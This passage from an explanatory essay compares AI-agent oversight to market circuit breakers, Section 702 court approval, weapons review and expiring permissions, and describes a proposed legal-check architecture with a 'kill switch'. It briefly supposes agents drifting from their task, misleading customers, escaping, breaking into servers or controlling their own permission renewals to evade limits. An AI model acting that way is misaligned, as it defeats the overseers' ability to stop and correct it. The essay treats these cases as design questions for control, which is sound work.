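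A companion regulation required trading venues to be able to cancel a firm's orders themselves, for instance after a regulator had suspended the firm. A stop order could then take effect even if the firm's own controls had failed. Cloud providers could have a similar duty for AI agents.

### Do halts calm a market?

The US market-wide trading halt took effect once between 1988 and the start of 2020, then four times in ten days in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic began.

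A halt may encourage the panic it is meant to prevent. Investors who may soon be unable to sell for 15 minutes have a reason to sell now, and their selling pushes the price closer to the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model that predicts the effect, then examines trading in E-Mini futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached the limit, prices swung more widely, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased.

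These patterns fit the model, but a crisis could produce many of them without a halt. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group whose members have an interest in defending their own safeguards, found that traders in March 2020 tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts and that prices were steadier afterwards. The New York Stock Exchange reported that the market settled near the 7 per cent threshold on three of the four days, though the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that the falls seemed to accelerate as the market approached it. Earlier research was also divided, according to *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015).

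Market-wide trading halts clearly worked badly in China. The country introduced one in January 2016 with a 5 per cent trigger, although large swings were common there. The halt operated on two of its first four days, and the second time, trading ended for the day within half an hour of opening. China quickly abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts made prices more volatile and delayed their adjustment to new information. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of Chinese shares that had their own price limits. On one measure, the pull towards those limits became six times as strong when the whole market was within 3 percentage points of a halt.

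Hui Chen told MIT Sloan that a threshold should be wide compared with a market's normal swings, and that regulators should look for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on price alone. The model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* supports this, because a halt based on volatility had weaker side effects than one based on price. In a simulation, *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found that halting trading was better than limiting the price only when the halt applied to individual shares and the fall came from mistaken orders, the closest comparison to a malfunctioning AI agent.

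Halting one thing can disrupt others that depend on it. On 24 August 2015, the single-share system paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Traders price an exchange-traded fund from the shares it holds, so pauses in those shares made the funds harder to price, and some funds fell much further than their holdings. Pausing an AI agent could similarly disrupt other agents that need its output.

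Reviewing a halt can take much longer than the halt itself. In September 2020 the SEC asked the exchanges to study the four 15-minute halts that March, and the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's *Report* followed on 31 March 2021.

### A court that approves the rules

Judges can also approve rules in advance that cover many later decisions. American foreign-intelligence surveillance traditionally required a court order for each target, except for short periods in emergencies. In 2008 Congress removed this requirement for foreigners abroad by adding Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Each year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence ask a special court to approve the categories of intelligence they want. The court also reviews the procedures for choosing targets, searching the data and protecting information about Americans. Analysts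 then choose the targets themselves.

The government reported about 290,000 targets for 2024. If the court's 11 judges had divided the targets among themselves and spent an hour on each, they would have needed about 13 years of full-time work.

The court discovered some serious failures only years later. In 2011 it learned that the National Security Agency was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year, because the agency's equipment could not separate them from messages it was allowed to collect. The court had approved the programme since 2008 without knowing this, and it ruled part of the programme unlawful. In a 2022 opinion, the court described how FBI staff had improperly searched surveillance data, more than 278,000 times according to press reports. Some of the searches were for information about protesters and donors to a political campaign.

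One cause was that the FBI's search software included Section 702 data unless staff opted out, a default the bureau reversed in 2021. Its searches for information about Americans fell from nearly 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 the following year. A single large cyber investigation accounted for much of the earlier total, so the new default doesn't explain the whole fall. Still, changing the software probably did more than another annual approval of the written rules could have. A court that approved rules for a fleet of AI agents would need similar software to enforce them, as well as independent checks during the year.

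### Reviewing a weapon before its use

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must review most of these weapons before development and again before troops receive them, but they don't review each attack. The weapons' design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

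The directive also includes something close to a pre-authorised stop. A weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further instructions from an operator.

Advance review by senior officials isn't required for some operator-supervised weapons that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks. Operators of these weapons have among the least time to think. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Its operators had about a minute to decide. A British inquiry found that the computer's criteria for recognising that type of missile were much too broad for the threat in Iraq. Advance review is therefore not enough, because a weapon's safety also depends on the settings people choose for a particular place and time.

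### Checking each act against current authority

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose checking every legally significant act by an AI agent before it takes effect. An organisation would register the agent under a legally responsible person or company. It would set out the agent's powers in a document that pairs ordinary legal wording with code, and can refer to current legislation and court decisions. A separate program would then compare each act with these rules and reach one of four verdicts:

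- Allow: the act goes ahead.
- Deny: the program blocks it.
- Forward: the system that holds the agent's current permissions decides, or another system that the parties have chosen.
- Escalate: the responsible person decides.

Suppose a bank's agent may pay approved suppliers up to $50,000. The program would allow a $20,000 payment to one of them and deny a payment to a company under sanctions. It could forward an $80,000 payment to the system that can check whether the customer has just raised the limit. If the supplier disputed what the customer owed, the program could escalate the payment to a person.

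Approval would cover only the exact action the person saw, so the agent could not change the amount afterwards. If too many cases reached the reviewer, the system could narrow the agent's permissions or require a second approver. A learning component could make the checks stricter based on earlier decisions, but only a person could loosen them. This would reduce the reviewer's workload, but Blycha and colleagues accept that it can't make the reviewer think carefully before approving.

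The architecture also includes a "legal kill switch". When a company withdrew an agent's authority, the system would cancel the credentials of every agent the first one had created under that authority, and other participating organisations would refuse to deal with them. This could work even if the agents kept running. It would do little against an agent that breaks into a server, unless the program also controlled the agent's network connections.

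Most of this is still a design. Simulations are running on a supercomputer, but Blycha and colleagues have no results yet. They have not measured the delay the checks would add, finished specifying how one organisation would verify another's agent, or proved that an agent's permissions cannot grow as it passes them on. Their claims that the architecture would prevent certain failures are therefore untested.

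Researchers have tested simpler versions of some parts. Ben Kereopa-Yorke and Rodrigo Praino of Flinders University built a program that checks a language model's sources and sends risky questions to a person or refuses them. According to Blycha and colleagues, the program improved all four models in a test of about 12,600 responses. But the test covered single answers to government staff or the public, and the two researchers excluded autonomous agents from their recommendations. NVIDIA has released software that confines agents, and claims that its related hardware design can quarantine an escaping agent within milliseconds. Both tools enforce rules set by whoever deploys them, and those rules may be weaker than the law requires.

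### Permissions that lapse

An order to stop has no effect if it never arrives, and the Metropolitan Railway in London had a rule for this in 1898. When a train broke down, its guard walked back along the line and fixed small explosive charges, called detonators, to the rail. The driver of the next train had to stop on hearing an explosion and then proceed cautiously. Perez explains that if no further signal followed, the driver had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

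Many chemical plants follow a similar principle and move to a safe state when they lose power or a sensor's signal. An AI agent could work the same way, with permission to act that expires unless somebody renews it. In the architecture Blycha and colleagues propose, an agent would lose its authority if it failed to make contact on time. Even a company that never learned the authority had been withdrawn would stop trusting the agent's credential when it expired.

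A longer permission can delay a shutdown, but a shorter one makes it more likely that a fault in the renewal system will stop agents by mistake. With a ten-minute permission, an agent could act for up to ten minutes after officials blocked its renewal. If agents waited until the last moment to renew, even a brief fault would stop some of them. If they first tried after five minutes, they would have five minutes left to keep trying, so a shorter fault would stop none of them. A stop order would still take effect within ten minutes.

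If the company with 30,000 agents renewed each agent's permission every five minutes, it would have 360,000 renewals an hour, so a program would have to handle them. People would decide when the program should refuse. A program that renewed every permission without any checks would protect against lost signals but not against a misbehaving agent. An agent that controlled its own renewals could ignore the limit.

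An agent that loses contact should not always shut down immediately. In a hospital, for example, it may be safer to keep a pump running at its last approved setting and block any change. The same principle can apply to legal powers over longer periods. Congress gave Section 702 an end date but renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. These renewals suggest that legislators find it hard to let an established programme lapse.

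### When the limit is wrong

A limit works only if it measures the right thing. Perez describes an assistant that drifts away from its task in small steps. Each step is reasonable by itself, so none would trigger a halt. An agent could also stay within its spending limit and deal only with approved companies while misleading customers about prices. More rules would catch some of these cases, but people will not foresee all of them.

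Limits on a system's overall effect can contain harms whose cause nobody predicted. If a bank caps an agent's irreversible payments at $10,000 an hour and people need six hours to stop it, the loss can't exceed $60,000. But an hourly cap is weak protection if nobody notices the problem. An agent limited to copying 100 records an hour could copy 132,000 in the 55 days that OpenAI took to find the Medicare break-in. A second limit, on the total number of records copied, would force someone to look much sooner.

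Attackers can also target the mechanism that enforces a limit. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. The operator of an AI agent should therefore have more than one way to cut it off.

A limit that acts before a person decides will sometimes halt a system wrongly. If it wrongly stopped one decision in 10,000, the company with 30,000 agents would have 72 false halts a day. That might be tolerable if each halt affected one agent and took a person 15 minutes to clear, which would add up to 18 hours of work a day. It would be far worse if every false alarm stopped the whole fleet, so halting the fleet should require stronger evidence than halting one agent.

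Some legal standards are also hard to put into code. A program can check whether a payment exceeds $50,000, but deciding whether an action is "proportionate" requires someone to weigh the harm against the benefit in a particular case. Projects in New Zealand, Denmark, France and Australia have turned some laws into code, or drafted laws so that computers can apply them. According to Blycha and colleagues, most such work is still at the pilot stage and focuses on precise rules, such as those for calculating tax. They propose using an AI evaluator for vaguer standards, but it could make mistakes.

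Legislators or regulators can decide in advance that crossing a certain limit justifies a ten-minute halt. The program can then impose that halt, and a person can judge whether a longer or permanent one is proportionate. This is harder for weapons, since a brief halt can leave soldiers exposed. Blycha and colleagues would leave the final judgement to the commander and a legal officer.

It may also be unclear who is responsible when the person who set a limit is absent during the emergency. In 2017 the trading firm B2C2 used a program to sell ether, a cryptocurrency, on the exchange Quoine. The programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether in case market data failed. When a fault at Quoine cut off the data, the exchange's software bought B2C2's ether for other customers at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades.

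In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled that Quoine had no right to cancel the trades, because its contract lacked the kind of cancellation power that the London Metal Exchange later relied on in its nickel case. To decide whether B2C2 had exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. One of the five judges disagreed. Blycha and colleagues treat responsibility for autonomous systems as still unsettled.

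A legislature can make responsibility clearer before anything goes wrong, as Rule 15c3-5 does by requiring a yearly certification. An AI law could require a named executive to approve each limit, test the halt and record any change. If a limit failed, investigators could examine what the executive knew and whether the choice was reasonable at the time.
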